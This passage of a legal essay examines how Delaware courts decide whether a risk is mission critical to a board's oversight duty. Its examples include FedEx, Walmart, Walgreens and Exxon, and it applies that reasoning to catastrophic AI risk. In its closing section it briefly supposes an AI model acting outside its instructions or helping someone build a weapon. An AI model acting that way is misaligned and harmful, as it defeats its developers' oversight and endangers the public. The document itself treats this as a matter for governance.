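Boeing's segments had much in common. Defense, Space & Security adapted some of its military planes from airliners, including a patrol aircraft based on the 737 and a tanker based on the 767. Global Services looked after planes already flying, and Boeing Capital helped customers pay for new ones. A design flaw or a loss of trust in Boeing's engineering could therefore hurt several segments at once. The Aerospace Safety Committee oversees the safety of all the company's aerospace products and services, not only its airliners.

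Counting segments therefore makes Boeing look more diversified than it was. Most of the company depended in some way on aircraft that flew safely, so aircraft safety was central to the whole company. Other companies have divisions that share neither a product nor a hazard. Contaminated food in Amazon's grocery business, for example, would not make its cloud computing less reliable. A stockholder in such a company could cite *Boeing* to show that a company with several segments can still have a mission-critical risk, but she would need other authority to show that a danger confined to one division is critical to the parent. The Court of Chancery had come closer to that question a year before the first Boeing ruling, in a case about a small subsidiary of the drug distributor AmerisourceBergen.

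## Risks that sit in a small part of a large company

AmerisourceBergen sells medicines to pharmacies, hospitals and doctors. ACC Docket's *Managing Caremark Risks*, an article for company lawyers, describes it as a diversified business with hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue. One of its smaller subsidiaries filled syringes with drugs for cancer patients. Drug makers put a little more medicine in each vial than the label states, and the subsidiary pooled the surplus to fill extra syringes, allegedly in unsterile conditions. Companies in the group later paid $260 million to settle a criminal case over the syringes and $625 million for a civil one.

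In August 2020, in *Teamsters Local 443 v. Chou*, the Court of Chancery allowed a stockholder suit against AmerisourceBergen's directors to proceed. The board had hired outside lawyers to investigate, but its audit committee never received a report specifically about compliance. Slights (2021) pointed out this gap in *Pettry v. Smith*, a later ruling about FedEx, and added that none of the documents AmerisourceBergen handed over showed the board overseeing compliance with FDA rules.

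Drug safety still counted as mission critical, even though the syringes were a minor business, because the subsidiary had allegedly broken the law that governs the group's whole trade. A drug wholesaler's customers have to trust that what it ships is safe, whichever subsidiary packed it. Much depends on how broadly a court describes the risk. A judge will easily agree that drug safety is central to a drug company, but could well decide that syringe filling is not central to AmerisourceBergen.

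AmerisourceBergen resembles Boeing in this respect because the hazard in one unit was a version of the hazard everywhere else in the group. The case is less useful for assessing a danger unrelated to most of what a company sells. The cases involving contraband cigarettes at two parcel carriers and opioids at a supermarket chain are more useful for that.

### Cigarettes at UPS and FedEx

New York taxes cigarettes through licensed wholesalers, who pay the tax in advance and put a stamp on each pack. Some retailers on Native American reservations took orders for unstamped packs by phone and online, and parcel companies delivered the packs to homes across the state. State law forbids carriers from knowingly delivering cigarettes to anyone not authorized to receive them. In 2005 UPS settled an investigation by agreeing to audit its tobacco shippers, train its employees and pay up to $1,000 for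 each future violation.

Stockholders alleged that UPS kept the agreement until about 2010 and then let it lapse. The city and state sued the company in 2015 for at least $180 million. The stockholders filed their derivative suit the next year, before UPS had lost in court. Slights (2017) dismissed it in *Horman v. Abney*.

The suit covered about 78,000 illegal cigarette shipments between 2010 and 2014. By 2015, UPS was making more than 18.3 million deliveries a day. At that rate, and with 250 working days a year, about one package in 290,000 would have been an illegal cigarette shipment. But at $1,000 a violation, the 78,000 shipments would cost UPS $78 million under the 2005 agreement alone.

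The scale of the illegal shipments mattered in the UPS case only as evidence of what the directors knew. Slights later cited the ruling for the point that the magnitude and duration of illegal conduct can support an inference of bad faith. If half of UPS's packages had contained contraband, the directors could hardly have claimed ignorance. But a board can easily miss one package in 290,000, so the stockholders needed other evidence that the directors had knowingly neglected their duty.

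The stockholders did not have that evidence. They said the board did nothing after the audit committee heard three presentations about the shipments. But the company's documents described more training, better reporting, a data program to identify offenders and a process for investigating suspicious shipments, and the stockholders accepted that the board knew about this work. The court ruled more than two years before *Marchand*, so it did not decide whether cigarettes were mission critical to UPS.

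FedEx had signed a similar agreement with New York in 2006. In July 2012 an outside law firm found that the company was not complying, and FedEx's general counsel told the board. According to the complaint, illegal shipments continued until April 2016. FedEx paid $35.3 million in December 2018 to settle the government's cases, and a stockholder sued to make the directors repay it.

By then the courts had decided *Marchand* and *Clovis*, and both sides argued at length about whether the cigarettes were mission critical. Slights answered in his last footnote that the shipments and fines "constitute an infinitesimal fraction of the overall business FedEx does on a yearly basis." He compared 32,000 illegal deliveries over six years with an average of 7,538,000 packages a day, and the $35.3 million settlement with annual revenue of $65.5 billion. At those rates, the deliveries again amount to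 about six minutes' work, and the settlement to less than five hours' revenue.

Summaries of the ruling tend to stop at that point. ACC Docket, for instance, reports only that the shipments did not involve "mission critical" risks. But the footnote goes on to say that because the harm did not come from mission-critical operations, Slights would not infer bad faith from the breadth and severity of the illegal conduct alone, and the stockholder had to supply additional facts. He added that the flaw in her complaint was the lack of other facts about the directors' state of mind, not its failure to connect the cigarettes to mission-critical operations.

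So FedEx's size determined whether the risk was mission critical, but that question did not decide the case. A stockholder with good evidence that the directors had deliberately ignored the cigarette shipments could have won even though those shipments were a tiny fraction of the company's business. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal in *Pettry v. Smith* (2022) for the reasons the trial judge had given. Its one-paragraph order adds no reasons, so it gives the footnote some authority but does not show how far the footnote's point extends.

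The fraction also relies on deliveries from the wrong period, which would matter in a closer case. The stockholder was suing over what happened after the board's warning in July 2012, and Slights held that earlier shipments were not part of the harm at issue. But the 32,000 deliveries in his footnote all date from 2006 to 2012. The number of later shipments was probably tiny too, though the opinion does not include it.

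FedEx's response to the warning protected its directors. The board received at least eleven updates on the litigation between January 2014 and December 2015. It set up a committee to consider a stockholder's demand that FedEx sue its directors and officers. Managers disciplined employees, and by April 2016 the company had banned nearly all tobacco shipments. Slights contrasted this with AmerisourceBergen, where an outside investigation had led to no compliance reports.

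Slights's account is generous to the board. The stockholder pointed out that no minutes between July 2012 and February 2015 recorded a discussion of whether FedEx was obeying the agreement, as opposed to how the lawsuits were going. Slights thought this unsurprising while FedEx was contesting the claims, and he accepted that changing its practices sooner might have damaged its defense. A stricter judge might have questioned whether defending a lawsuit over illegal deliveries justified continuing to make them.

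He also relied on the company's size when he wrote that the complaint "supposes that this was the only challenge confronting this Board." This argument about limited attention is stronger for a large company than for a small one, because a board that oversees millions of deliveries a day can overlook a great deal in good faith. It is weakest where somebody has told the directors about the problem, as the general counsel had at FedEx. They can then argue that other problems deserved more of their time, but no longer that this one was too small for them to notice.

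### What a ratio leaves out

The cigarette ratios measure how often something went wrong. That is a reasonable way to measure the cigarette problem because each illegal delivery did a small and similar amount of harm. New York City demanded $6.5 million from FedEx in unpaid tax on one customer's shipments, or about $25 a carton if the demand covered the 260,000 cartons the city later sued over.

The method fails when a single event can do enormous harm. Nearly all of Blue Bell's ice cream presumably harmed nobody, and nearly every 737 MAX flight landed safely. Counting servings or flights would have made safety look like a trivial concern for both companies.

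Catastrophic AI risk is an extreme example of the same problem. A popular AI model might answer billions of harmless questions for each answer that helps somebody build a weapon. Measured by frequency, like the cigarettes at FedEx, the dangerous answer would be far less significant than an unstamped carton, although it could contribute to thousands of deaths. No rare disaster could count as a central risk under that measure.

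How large a problem looks also depends on what it is compared with. FedEx's illegal deliveries were a small share of all its packages but would have been a larger share of its tobacco shipments. Its settlement was small relative to revenue and would have looked somewhat larger relative to profit. Neither opinion gives a rule for choosing between these comparisons, and neither case required one, because in both the board had responded to the problem.

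### Insulin pens at Walgreens

At Walgreens the trouble arose in the main business, pharmacy, which accounted for more than 78 percent of the company's sales in 2020. Its software did not let pharmacists dispense less than a full box of five insulin pens, even if a patient needed fewer. Government health programs sometimes refused to pay because five pens would last longer than their rules allowed. Pharmacists would then resubmit the claim for five pens but understate how many days they would last. The software used the false figure to schedule refill reminders, so it sent them too early, and the programs paid for insulin that patients did not yet need.

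In 2019, Walgreens paid $209.2 million to settle the government's case. In *Clem v. Skinner* (2024), Vice Chancellor Will dismissed the stockholders' suit. She described the subject as "well beneath the board's typical purview" because it concerned billing for a single product.

Will's description of the risk is much narrower than the one that fits AmerisourceBergen. Pens are one of thousands of products, but the rules on billing government programs apply across a pharmacy chain, and Walgreens had told investors that breaking such rules could have a material adverse effect on its reputation and profitability. A judge could just as easily have called the risk "compliance with government billing rules," which sounds like a matter for the board. Similarly, if the AmerisourceBergen case had come before Will, she could have described its subject as filling practices for a single line of syringes.

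The same choice will arise with AI. A single event could be described as "the results of one safety test on one model", which sounds like a matter for engineers, or as "whether the company's AI can help somebody cause mass casualties", which sounds like a matter for directors.

Walgreens's size made it easier to believe that the directors acted in good faith, but there was plenty of other evidence, and the dismissal did not depend on the narrow description. The audit committee learned of the government's investigation in January 2017 and received updates at each of its six meetings between April and October. It heard the details of a whistleblower's allegations that October, and Walgreens changed the software the following April. Weinstein, Richter and Epstein report in *2024 Caremark Developments* that Will found a good-faith effort to set up and monitor a compliance system and treated the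 software fix as evidence against bad faith.

The stockholders had also cited other legal violations at Walgreens as warnings. Will answered that "[k]nowledge of illegality in one corner of a vast business" did not put directors on notice of a different problem elsewhere. This reasoning helps directors of diversified companies considerably. A fine for mishandling personal data, for example, would probably not count as a warning that the company's AI models could help somebody make a biological weapon. A stockholder who sued would need to point to a warning much more closely related to the harm that occurred.

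Weinstein and colleagues also read the ruling as suggesting that a valid oversight claim requires a calamity and an injury that is not merely financial. That would roughly fit the pattern of cases, since claims over cigarettes and insulin billing failed while claims over contaminated ice cream and airliner crashes survived. But it cannot be a complete account of the law, because the 2009 suit over financial fraud at AIG survived a motion to dismiss, and the stockholders of Clovis were suing over a collapse in its share price. Another possible explanation for the pattern is that the boards in the cigarette and insulin cases had better records of responding.

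A very large financial loss also does not make up for missing evidence about the directors. The health insurer Centene paid more than $500 million after some officers allegedly inflated their bonuses by reporting inaccurate data. According to ACC Docket, the Court of Chancery dismissed the stockholders' suit in July 2024, in part because the complaint did not show that most of the directors knew the company's compliance system was inadequate.

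The clearest statement of how the size of a risk bears on bad faith comes from a dispute about corporate jets. Executives of the shoe company Skechers had made heavy personal use of its two airplanes, and managers never gave a board committee the policy it had requested on the subject. The court reasoned that for some grave risks "there is only one right answer: to take tangible action addressing that risk." The smaller the risk, the easier it is to find an innocent explanation for doing nothing. The flights had cost Skechers $5.3 million in reimbursed taxes and expenses, while its operating expenses were about $2.5 billion a year, as Weinstein and colleagues note.

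This sliding scale is more useful for catastrophic risks than the cigarette ratios are, because it depends on the gravity of the risk and not on how much business the responsible unit does. A division with 1 percent of revenue could rank near the top of the scale if its product could kill thousands of people. But the scale is of limited use to a stockholder if the board never learned of the risk, because a court would use it to judge directors who knew about a problem and did nothing.

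### Opioids at Walmart

Walmart runs more than 5,000 pharmacies inside its stores. They belong to its Health and Wellness Division, which has brought in at least 8 percent of the company's revenue every year since 2011. Opioids account for only part of that revenue. Until 2018 Walmart also supplied its own pharmacies as a wholesale distributor, and it distributed more than five billion opioid pills between 2006 and 2012.

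The Controlled Substances Act sets up a closed system for controlled drugs, in which every manufacturer, distributor, pharmacy and prescriber must register. Pharmacists have to look for warning signs, such as early refills or prescriptions from distant doctors, and refuse to fill prescriptions they judge suspicious. In 2009 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) accused a Walmart pharmacy in San Diego of filling prescriptions from doctors who were not licensed in California. Walmart disputed this, but in 2011 it signed a settlement that required a compliance program at all its pharmacies for four years.

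According to the complaint, Walmart wrote the policies but did not fund what they required. The team responsible estimated that its projects would cost $40 million but received $11 million. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Chancery Rejects Dismissal of Caremark Claims Against Walmart's Officers and Directors* (2023) notes that the court counted this lack of infrastructure against the company.

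The directors had seen some of this. In January 2012 a senior executive told two board committees that significant problems remained unresolved and that a new plan would achieve compliance in five years. The settlement was due to expire well before then, in a little over three years. A March 2013 report to the audit committee rated each project's progress green, yellow or red, and it rated a tool for spotting suspicious activity red. Work on the tool had stopped because Walmart had not bought enough database capacity.

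The stockholders alleged three kinds of lawbreaking: breaches of the DEA settlement, breaches of the Act by Walmart's pharmacies and breaches of the Act by its distribution business. For each, they brought a Massey claim, a red-flags claim and an information-systems claim. On April 26, 2023, Laster let the claims about the settlement and the pharmacies proceed but dismissed those about distribution.

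That result depended on how well the complaint connected directors to each kind of violation, because the court had to decide whether enough of them faced a substantial likelihood of liability. The division's share of revenue cannot explain it. The pharmacies and the distribution business that supplied them handled the same drugs under the same statute, so any argument that opioids were too small a part of Walmart to concern its board would apply to both.

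*Chancery Sets Out Reasons Why DEA Pact Dispenser Duty Charges Passed Pre-Suit* (Reynolds, 2023) summarizes the surviving case as a claim that fiduciaries chose to put opioid profits ahead of the DEA settlement. Whether the risk is central to the company hardly matters for such a claim, because a court needs to know how important a risk is when it has to infer something from a board's silence. If the directors were told that the company was breaking the law and decided to save money, the court has much less to infer, even if the unit involved brings in little revenue.

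The Walmart case therefore shows that a stockholder can sue over a risk in a division with 8 percent of revenue, but not that 8 percent is enough to make a risk mission critical. ACC Docket treats the ruling as an extension of the duty of oversight to "central compliance risks" that lack the obvious importance of airplane safety at Boeing. That reading is fair, but it is easier to call a risk central once the government has made the company sign an agreement about it. Walmart had also acknowledged in public filings that its business depended on obeying controlled-substance rules.

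The case never reached trial. The D&O Diary's *Walmart Opioid-Related Duty of Oversight Derivative Suit Settled for $123 Million* (2024) describes a complaint with one count against the directors and another against the officers. After the ruling, Walmart's board handed the claims to a special litigation committee, which takes over a derivative suit and decides what to do with it. The D&O Diary reports that the committee had one member and that the parties then went to mediation. Laster approved the settlement in December 2024. Berman Tabacco (2025), one of the law firms that brought the suit, calls it the second-largest settlement of a derivative oversight case in Delaware history. Walmart also agreed to maintain certain governance practices for at least five years.

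The settlement is about 4 percent of the $3.1 billion that Walmart had agreed to pay nationwide over opioids. Even a successful oversight suit may recover only a small part of what the company lost.

AmerisourceBergen also faced an opioid suit, but distributing drugs is its main business, so the parties argued over whether it had broken the law rather than whether the activity was a sideline. A federal court found after a trial that the company had complied, and the Court of Chancery then dismissed the stockholders' claims. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that dismissal in December 2023. Weinstein and colleagues call the grounds somewhat technical but think the decision shows that Delaware courts remain open to oversight claims after an extreme disaster.

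### Harassment at McDonald's

In two rulings in early 2023, the Court of Chancery treated sexual harassment at McDonald's as a risk that the company's directors and officers had to oversee, even though any employer can face it and it has no special connection with selling hamburgers.

Lawyers disagree about whether the court treated harassment at McDonald's as a mission-critical risk. Weinstein and colleagues write that the court considered harassment and employee safety mission critical, but also that it applied the duty of oversight to "key compliance risks" that are not. ACC Docket emphasizes the second point and says the court treated central compliance risks as a separate category. That reading fits the case better, because McDonald's could keep selling hamburgers during a harassment scandal, whereas Blue Bell could not sell ice cream that people believed was contaminated. On either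 reading, a risk can require the board's attention even if it doesn't come from the main product.

According to ACC Docket, the court looked at what McDonald's had written about "respectful workplaces" in its policies, risk assessments and publicity. If a company has said publicly that a subject is vital to its business, it will struggle to argue in court that its directors could reasonably ignore it.

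This gives companies a reason to write less candid risk assessments. A lawyer might advise managers to describe every danger as blandly as they can, so that no document shows that the board should have paid attention. But a bland assessment can also leave the directors uninformed, and a board with no serious record of a well-known danger is in a worse position if the danger materializes. An internal assessment that ranks a risk above others is better evidence of what the directors understood than public statements are, because companies call many things a priority.

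As in the FedEx case, the importance of the risk did not decide the outcome. The court dismissed the claims against the directors because they had responded to the problem, but let the claim against the head of human resources proceed because he had allegedly ignored warnings in his own department.

That difference could matter a great deal in a diversified company. ACC Docket suggests that courts may be quicker to find bad faith when an officer neglects a risk central to his own job, even if it is less important to the company as a whole. By that reasoning, the head of a conglomerate's AI division would have to watch for dangers from its models even if those dangers were not mission critical to the parent. The directors could still argue about how much of their own attention the dangers deserved.

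### When a risk becomes central

Harassment at McDonald's and opioids at Walmart were not obviously central the way food safety was at Blue Bell. Laster allowed for such risks by saying that a minor risk can pass a tipping point and become a core one. ACC Docket notes that he gave cybersecurity as an example of a risk that changes over time. It adds that in doubtful cases courts may defer to directors and managers on which risks are central, though contrary statements by the company can count against them.

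Walmart's history suggests what might move a risk past that point. In 2009 the DEA complained about one pharmacy in San Diego, which a board overseeing thousands of pharmacies could reasonably leave to managers. The 2011 settlement covered every Walmart pharmacy and bound the company for four years. After that, it would have been hard to argue that the subject was too minor for the directors. At another company, dozens of steps might lie between the first complaint and such a settlement, and a court would have to decide in hindsight which step made the risk a matter for the board.

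An agreement with a regulator does not by itself make directors liable. UPS and FedEx had both signed agreements about cigarettes, and the stockholder who sued over FedEx did not argue that its agreement was a warning of continued illegal shipments. Walgreens' five-year compliance agreement expired in 2013, but the company kept parts of the resulting system in place, which helped its directors. An agreement makes it hard to say that a risk was unknown or unimportant, but the stockholder still has to show that the board did nothing about it.

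A companion ruling two weeks before the main Walmart decision makes the exact date less important. On April 12, 2023, Laster rejected the defendants' argument that the stockholders had sued too late, and decided for the first time how to measure the timeliness of an information-systems claim. A court counts back three years from the date the stockholder began pursuing the claim and asks whether any of the wrongful conduct continued into that period.

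The stockholders had started seeking Walmart's documents on May 4, 2020, so the period began on May 4, 2017. Walmart was still distributing opioids then and finished winding down that business in April 2018, so the claims about distribution were in time, although they failed two weeks later for other reasons. The alleged problems at the pharmacies also continued into the period.

The DEA settlement had expired in March 2015, more than two years before the cutoff for a timely claim. Laster let those claims continue for the time being because stockholders are entitled to assume that directors are doing their job, and Walmart had not disclosed the settlement. At that stage of the case, he could infer that stockholders had no information about the alleged violations until March 2020. If a company keeps an agreement with its regulator secret, the deadline for suing over it may not protect the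 directors.

If the reasoning carries over to a risk that grows gradually, a stockholder only has to prove that, at some time during the three years, the risk was central and the board still had no system for hearing about it. The stockholder does not have to prove exactly when it became central. Directors who decided in 2019 that advanced AI did not yet need its own reporting system may have been right, but that decision would give them little protection against a suit brought in 2026 if they had never reconsidered it.

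No claim in the table below failed because the unit was too small for the board to need a reporting system. UPS, FedEx and Walgreens had each acted on the problem by the time stockholders sued. The insulin pens in the Walgreens case were one product in a business that made most of the company's sales, and the directors won. Most of the case against Walmart's directors survived, even though its pharmacies belonged to a division with a much smaller share of revenue. A unit's size affects what a court will infer about directors, but so far it has been a poor predictor of who wins.

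| Case | Part of the company involved | Kind of harm | Regulation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPS (2017) | About 78,000 illegal shipments over 2010 to 2014, against more than 18.3 million deliveries a day | Unpaid cigarette taxes | Federal and New York cigarette laws; 2005 agreement with New York | Dismissed |
| FedEx (2021) | About 32,000 illegal deliveries over 2006 to 2012, against about 7.5 million packages a day | Unpaid cigarette taxes | Federal and New York cigarette laws; 2006 agreement with New York | Dismissed; affirmed in 2022 |
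| Walgreens (2024) | One product within a pharmacy business that made over 78 percent of sales | Overbilling of health programs | Laws on false claims; rules of government health programs | Dismissed |
| AmerisourceBergen, syringes (2020) | A small subsidiary of a drug distributor | Danger to cancer patients | FDA rules on drug safety | Survived |
| AmerisourceBergen, opioids (2023) | The main drug distribution business | Opioid misuse | Controlled Substances Act | Dismissed, then revived on appeal |
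| Walmart (2023) | A health division with at least 8 percent of revenue | Opioid misuse | Controlled Substances Act; 2011 DEA settlement | Pharmacy and DEA settlement claims survived; distribution claims dismissed; settled for $123 million |
| McDonald's (2023) | The whole workforce | Sexual harassment | Employment law | Claims against directors dismissed; claim against head of human resources survived |

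## Exxon and climate risk: what courts have and have not decided

No known ruling holds that climate change is mission critical at Exxon Mobil or that its directors failed to oversee it, although people often name Exxon beside Boeing as a large company with a mission-critical risk. The comparison seems natural because Exxon's main products warm the planet when customers burn them, and the damage could be enormous. The known stockholder suits over Exxon and climate change are about what the company told investors and the public. Delaware law did not govern the directors' duties, because Exxon was a New Jersey corporation until July 2026.

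### The suits over Exxon's statements

Between November 2016 and July 2017, three stockholders wrote to Exxon's board and demanded that it investigate possible misconduct. The company gave its side of the story in Exxon Mobil's *Nominal Defendant's and Defendants' Motion to Dismiss and Brief in Support* (2021), which sorts the allegations into four theories:

- Climate laws would stop Exxon from extracting some of its oil and gas, and it should have told investors that these reserves were "stranded" and written them down.
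- Exxon told investors that it planned projects on the assumption that greenhouse gas rules would become expensive, but it actually used lower costs, or none.
- It did not properly warn investors that it would have to remove some oil and gas from its official count of proved reserves at the end of 2016.
- It should have reduced the stated value of some Rocky Mountain gas assets at the end of 2015.

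All four theories concern statements and accounts. Suppose the ferry company states in its annual report that every hull passed inspection, when a tenth failed. Investors could sue over the false statement even if the board had discussed hulls every month. If the company instead publishes nothing about hulls and the board never asks about them, the company has misled nobody, but the directors may have breached their duty of oversight.

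The same facts can support both kinds of suit. Clovis's directors signed a prospectus with an inflated response rate after allegedly ignoring signs that the rate was wrong. Exxon's stockholders could similarly have argued that the board ignored signs of bad accounting, but the neglected risk would have been inaccurate reporting, not climate change itself.

Exxon's board responded to the demands by forming a working group of three outside directors, which hired the law firm Simpson Thacher. Over almost three years, the firm reviewed more than 1.25 million pages and interviewed 25 people. The resulting 275-page report found no merit in the allegations and warned that a suit against Exxon's directors and officers would weaken the company's defense in other cases. In January 2020, all eleven directors, ten of them outsiders, voted to reject the demands.

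By then stockholders had sued in federal court in Texas, which eventually combined seven suits. The Climate Litigation Database's entry for *In re Exxon Mobil Corp. Derivative Litigation* lists claims for breach of fiduciary duty, waste and unjust enrichment. The early complaints accused Exxon of "a well-documented history of intentionally misleading the public" about climate change.

### Why New Jersey law mattered

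New Jersey's *Chapter 42* requires a stockholder to make a written demand before bringing any derivative suit, and usually to wait 90 days unless the company rejects the demand sooner. The court must dismiss the suit if the independent directors decide in good faith, after a reasonable inquiry, that it is not in the company's interests.

Delaware judges reach the question of oversight because stockholders there can plead demand futility. Under the New Jersey statute, the judge mainly examines how the board handled a stockholder's demand to sue. A court could therefore dismiss the suit against Exxon's directors without considering whether they had overseen climate risk.

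Something similar happened in a stockholder suit over Johnson & Johnson's talcum powder. The stockholder alleged that directors and officers let the company keep selling the powder despite research linking it to ovarian cancer and tests that indicated asbestos. The case involved the safety of a consumer product, as at Blue Bell. But the defendants argued mainly that the stockholder had not made the demand New Jersey law requires, and the court dismissed the claims without prejudice, in a ruling reproduced by Counsel Stack.

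The US District Court for the Northern District of Texas has decided very little about Exxon. In August 2021 it issued a two-page order, also called *In re Exxon Mobil Corporation Derivative Litigation*, in which it denied the lead plaintiff's request for evidence about how the board had rejected the demands but allowed an amended complaint. The order does not assess the directors' conduct.

The new complaint borrowed allegations from a lawsuit by the Massachusetts attorney general, including that Exxon had misrepresented the environmental benefits of some products. Exxon moved to dismiss and said the plaintiffs had never asked its board to investigate those allegations. The last entry for the case in the Climate Litigation Database is a brief that Exxon and its directors filed on October 29, 2021. Neither the database nor Law360's news page for the litigation, *Von Colditz v. Woods et al*,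 lists a ruling on the motion, so it is unclear whether the case is still pending.

### Other cases about Exxon

Exxon has won the related cases that were decided after trial. In 2019 a New York judge rejected the state attorney general's claims that Exxon had misled investors about the carbon costs it used in planning. According to Exxon Mobil, the state did not call as a witness any investor who claimed to have been misled. The Securities and Exchange Commission closed its own investigation in 2018.

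Investors also brought a securities class action, suing for their own losses rather than on the company's behalf. They alleged that Exxon had lied about its reserves to protect its credit rating and borrow $12 billion on favorable terms. A judge let the case proceed in 2018. In *Exxon Investors' Climate Suit Turns Up The Heat On Oil Cos* (2018), Biles and England called the judge's opinion surprisingly friendly to shareholders. But a jury cleared Exxon in May 2026 (Brewer, *Texas Jury Clears Exxon Of 10-Year Securities Class Action*, 2026), and the judge refused a new trial that September (Brewer, *Court Lets Stand Exxon Win In Decade-Old Securities Case*, 2026).

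The New York judge and the Texas jury decided whether Exxon had misled investors. A company can describe its finances accurately while its directors ignore a serious danger, so these decisions don't show that Exxon's board oversaw climate risk well.

Massachusetts's deception case against Exxon continues. *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil* (Kusnetz, 2026) reports that the attorney general's filings include previously undisclosed documents about the company's internal deliberations. Such documents could help a stockholder with a separate oversight claim if they showed what had reached the board.

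The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 resembles the Boeing crashes more closely than climate change does, because it was a single accident in the company's main business. But the spill came seven years before *Caremark* and thirty before *Marchand*, so any court that ruled on the directors' conduct in the years after it could not have applied the idea of a mission-critical risk. New Jersey law would also have governed the directors' duties.

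Texas law would govern a new suit because Exxon completed the move of its legal home there on July 1, 2026, after stockholders approved it with 71.3 percent of the vote (Exxon Mobil, *Current Report (Form 8-K)*, 2026). Texas lets companies require stockholders to own a minimum amount of stock before they sue. Exxon said it did not plan to raise its thresholds, The Spokesman-Review reported in *Exxon wins shareholder backing for legal move to Texas*.

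### ClientEarth and Shell

An English case came closer to testing how an oil company's board had handled climate change. In February 2023 ClientEarth, a nonprofit environmental law organization that owned 27 shares in Shell, filed a derivative claim against Shell's directors. It alleged that their strategy for managing climate risk was inadequate and breached their duties to the company.

ClientEarth also alleged that Shell's directors had failed to comply with a Dutch court order. The May 2021 order required Shell to cut emissions by 45 percent by 2030, according to CMS's *ClientEarth's derivative claim against directors for alleged breaches of duties*. A Dutch appeal court overturned the order in November 2024, after the English court had ruled.

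In England a stockholder needs the court's permission to continue a derivative claim, and must first show a prima facie case, meaning one that would succeed if the other side did not answer it. In May 2023 Mr Justice Trower refused ClientEarth permission to continue its climate claim against Shell's directors, without holding a hearing. ClientEarth asked for a hearing, and he refused again that July in the High Court's *ClientEarth v Shell Plc* (2023). ClientEarth then applied for permission to appeal, according to Global Relay's *Court stymies climate claim against Shell's directors*, but no known ruling has overturned his decision.

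The law firm Enyo Law explains that courts will not generally interfere in a company's management decisions, particularly where directors must balance different considerations. Shell already had a climate strategy, and to find it inadequate, as ClientEarth asked, the judge would have had to decide how quickly Shell should change its business. That depends on forecasts of energy demand, fuel prices and government policy, and on how much profit to give up now to avoid losses later. Directors are better placed than judges to make that choice, and they are accountable to stockholders if they choose badly.

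A Delaware court would probably have treated most of the claim as a disagreement with a business decision. To bring an information-systems claim, a plaintiff would have had to allege that Shell's directors had no way of learning about climate risk, which is implausible because the board had a climate strategy. The allegation about the Dutch order was more like a Massey claim, because a company cannot choose to disobey a binding order as a business decision. Trower nevertheless found no prima facie case that the directors had breached their duties.

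The judge also found substance in Shell's argument that ClientEarth had an ulterior motive, as Hogan Lovells reported in *English Court denies permission for ClientEarth climate claim against Shell directors*. A derivative claim is supposed to benefit the company, and a campaign group with 27 shares has almost no financial interest in whether Shell makes money. That does not make ClientEarth's argument about climate risk wrong.

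### How far the comparison applies to AI

Climate change harms many people who will never own Exxon shares or buy its fuel. Similarly, if an AI model helped somebody start a pandemic, most of the victims might never have used the model. But a derivative suit recovers only the company's own losses, which were huge at Boeing. If an AI developer escaped liability for an attack and kept its customers, such a suit might recover little, even if the attack killed many people.

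Directors in both industries can also point out that forecasts are disputed. Scientists know that burning oil warms the planet, but the cost to an oil company depends on future laws and technology. Experts on AI disagree more fundamentally, including about how likely a catastrophe is. A board that hears two credible forecasts and relies on the more optimistic one has probably acted in good faith, but a board that never asked for a forecast is in a weaker position.

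People who worry about AI could buy a few shares in Alphabet or Microsoft and sue, as ClientEarth did with Shell. They would probably face questions about their motives. They may find it easier to challenge a company's public statements about safety than its board's oversight, because board papers are usually private. As with Exxon, a suit over statements would not decide whether catastrophic AI risk was mission critical.

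The comparison is much weaker in how the harm happens. Gasoline produces emissions when it is used as intended. Exxon's directors do not need a reporting system to know this, and no safety inspection would prevent the emissions. The company can reduce them substantially only by selling less fuel or different products, which is a question of strategy.

An AI catastrophe would more likely come from a particular failure or misuse, such as a model acting outside its instructions or a customer getting around its safeguards. Managers can test for these problems before releasing a model, record near misses, and report the test results and near misses to the board. Directors can require this and still let the company sell the model. Oversight law suits this kind of risk better than it suits emissions, because a judge can examine whether the board received safety reports without deciding what the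 company should sell.

A stockholder would also find it easier to gather evidence about a sudden disaster than about climate change. The disaster would have a date, a measurable cost to the company and perhaps earlier warnings, as Boeing had in the Lion Air crash. It is much harder to trace a flood to one company's oil, or to identify the meeting at which its directors should have acted.

Some decisions about AI do not fit this pattern because they are questions of strategy. How quickly to build more capable models is one, like how much oil to produce. A stockholder who argued that Microsoft's directors should have slowed down would be asking for something close to what ClientEarth wanted from Shell. She would have a more conventional oversight claim if she could show that the directors never asked whether anybody had tested the models for dangerous abilities.

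Exxon is also a poor guide on diversification. Oil and gas are its main business, whereas Amazon's directors can point to several large businesses that long predate its frontier models. Even if a court one day held that climate change was mission critical at Exxon, the ruling would not settle how much attention Amazon's directors owe to a danger from one part of the company.

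## Legal violations, business risks and the new laws on frontier AI

Before the 2008 financial crisis, Citigroup built up a large exposure to subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with poor credit. When the housing market fell, the bank lost billions of dollars, and its stockholders brought a derivative suit that broadly resembled the one over Blue Bell's ice cream. In both cases, the directors had allegedly disregarded warnings of a danger growing inside the company. But food safety law regulated how Blue Bell made ice cream, while Citigroup's stockholders did not claim that the bank had broken a law by holding too much mortgage debt.

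Chancellor William Chandler dismissed the oversight claims in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litig* (2009). The only claim that survived concerned a $68 million severance package for the former chief executive, Charles Prince, according to Troutman's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses Claims for Breach of Fiduciary Duty* (2009).

A judge can check whether a ferry company inspected its hulls, because the law sets the schedule. To decide whether it bought too many boats before a recession, the judge would have to work out what a sensible person would have expected at the time. Chandler thought it "almost impossible" for a court to do this in hindsight. If stockholders could sue over every business risk that turned out badly, judges would end up making companies' business decisions after the fact.

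Gentile and Christensen (2009) thought that the Citigroup ruling was the first to acknowledge a duty to oversee business risk, but that it made the duty extraordinarily hard to enforce. Potter Anderson's *In re Citigroup Inc., S'holder Deriv. Lit* explains that directors must still watch for misconduct and illegality, but are personally liable for failing to monitor ordinary business risks only if they acted in bad faith. But in a 2011 case about Goldman Sachs, the Court of Chancery wrote that it had "not definitively stated" whether the duty of oversight covers business risk.

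Citigroup had many other businesses, but Chandler's reasoning would also protect a bank that only bought mortgages. A later case about ProAssurance, which insures healthcare providers against malpractice claims, illustrates this. In 2015 the company took on a larger healthcare institution than it usually insured, and by 2020 it had to announce that it had not set aside enough money for claims. Deciding what to insure is as central to an insurer as food safety is to an ice cream maker. The court nevertheless dismissed the stockholders' suit in 2023 because the warnings "were of business risks—not illegality", in a passage Weinstein and colleagues quote.

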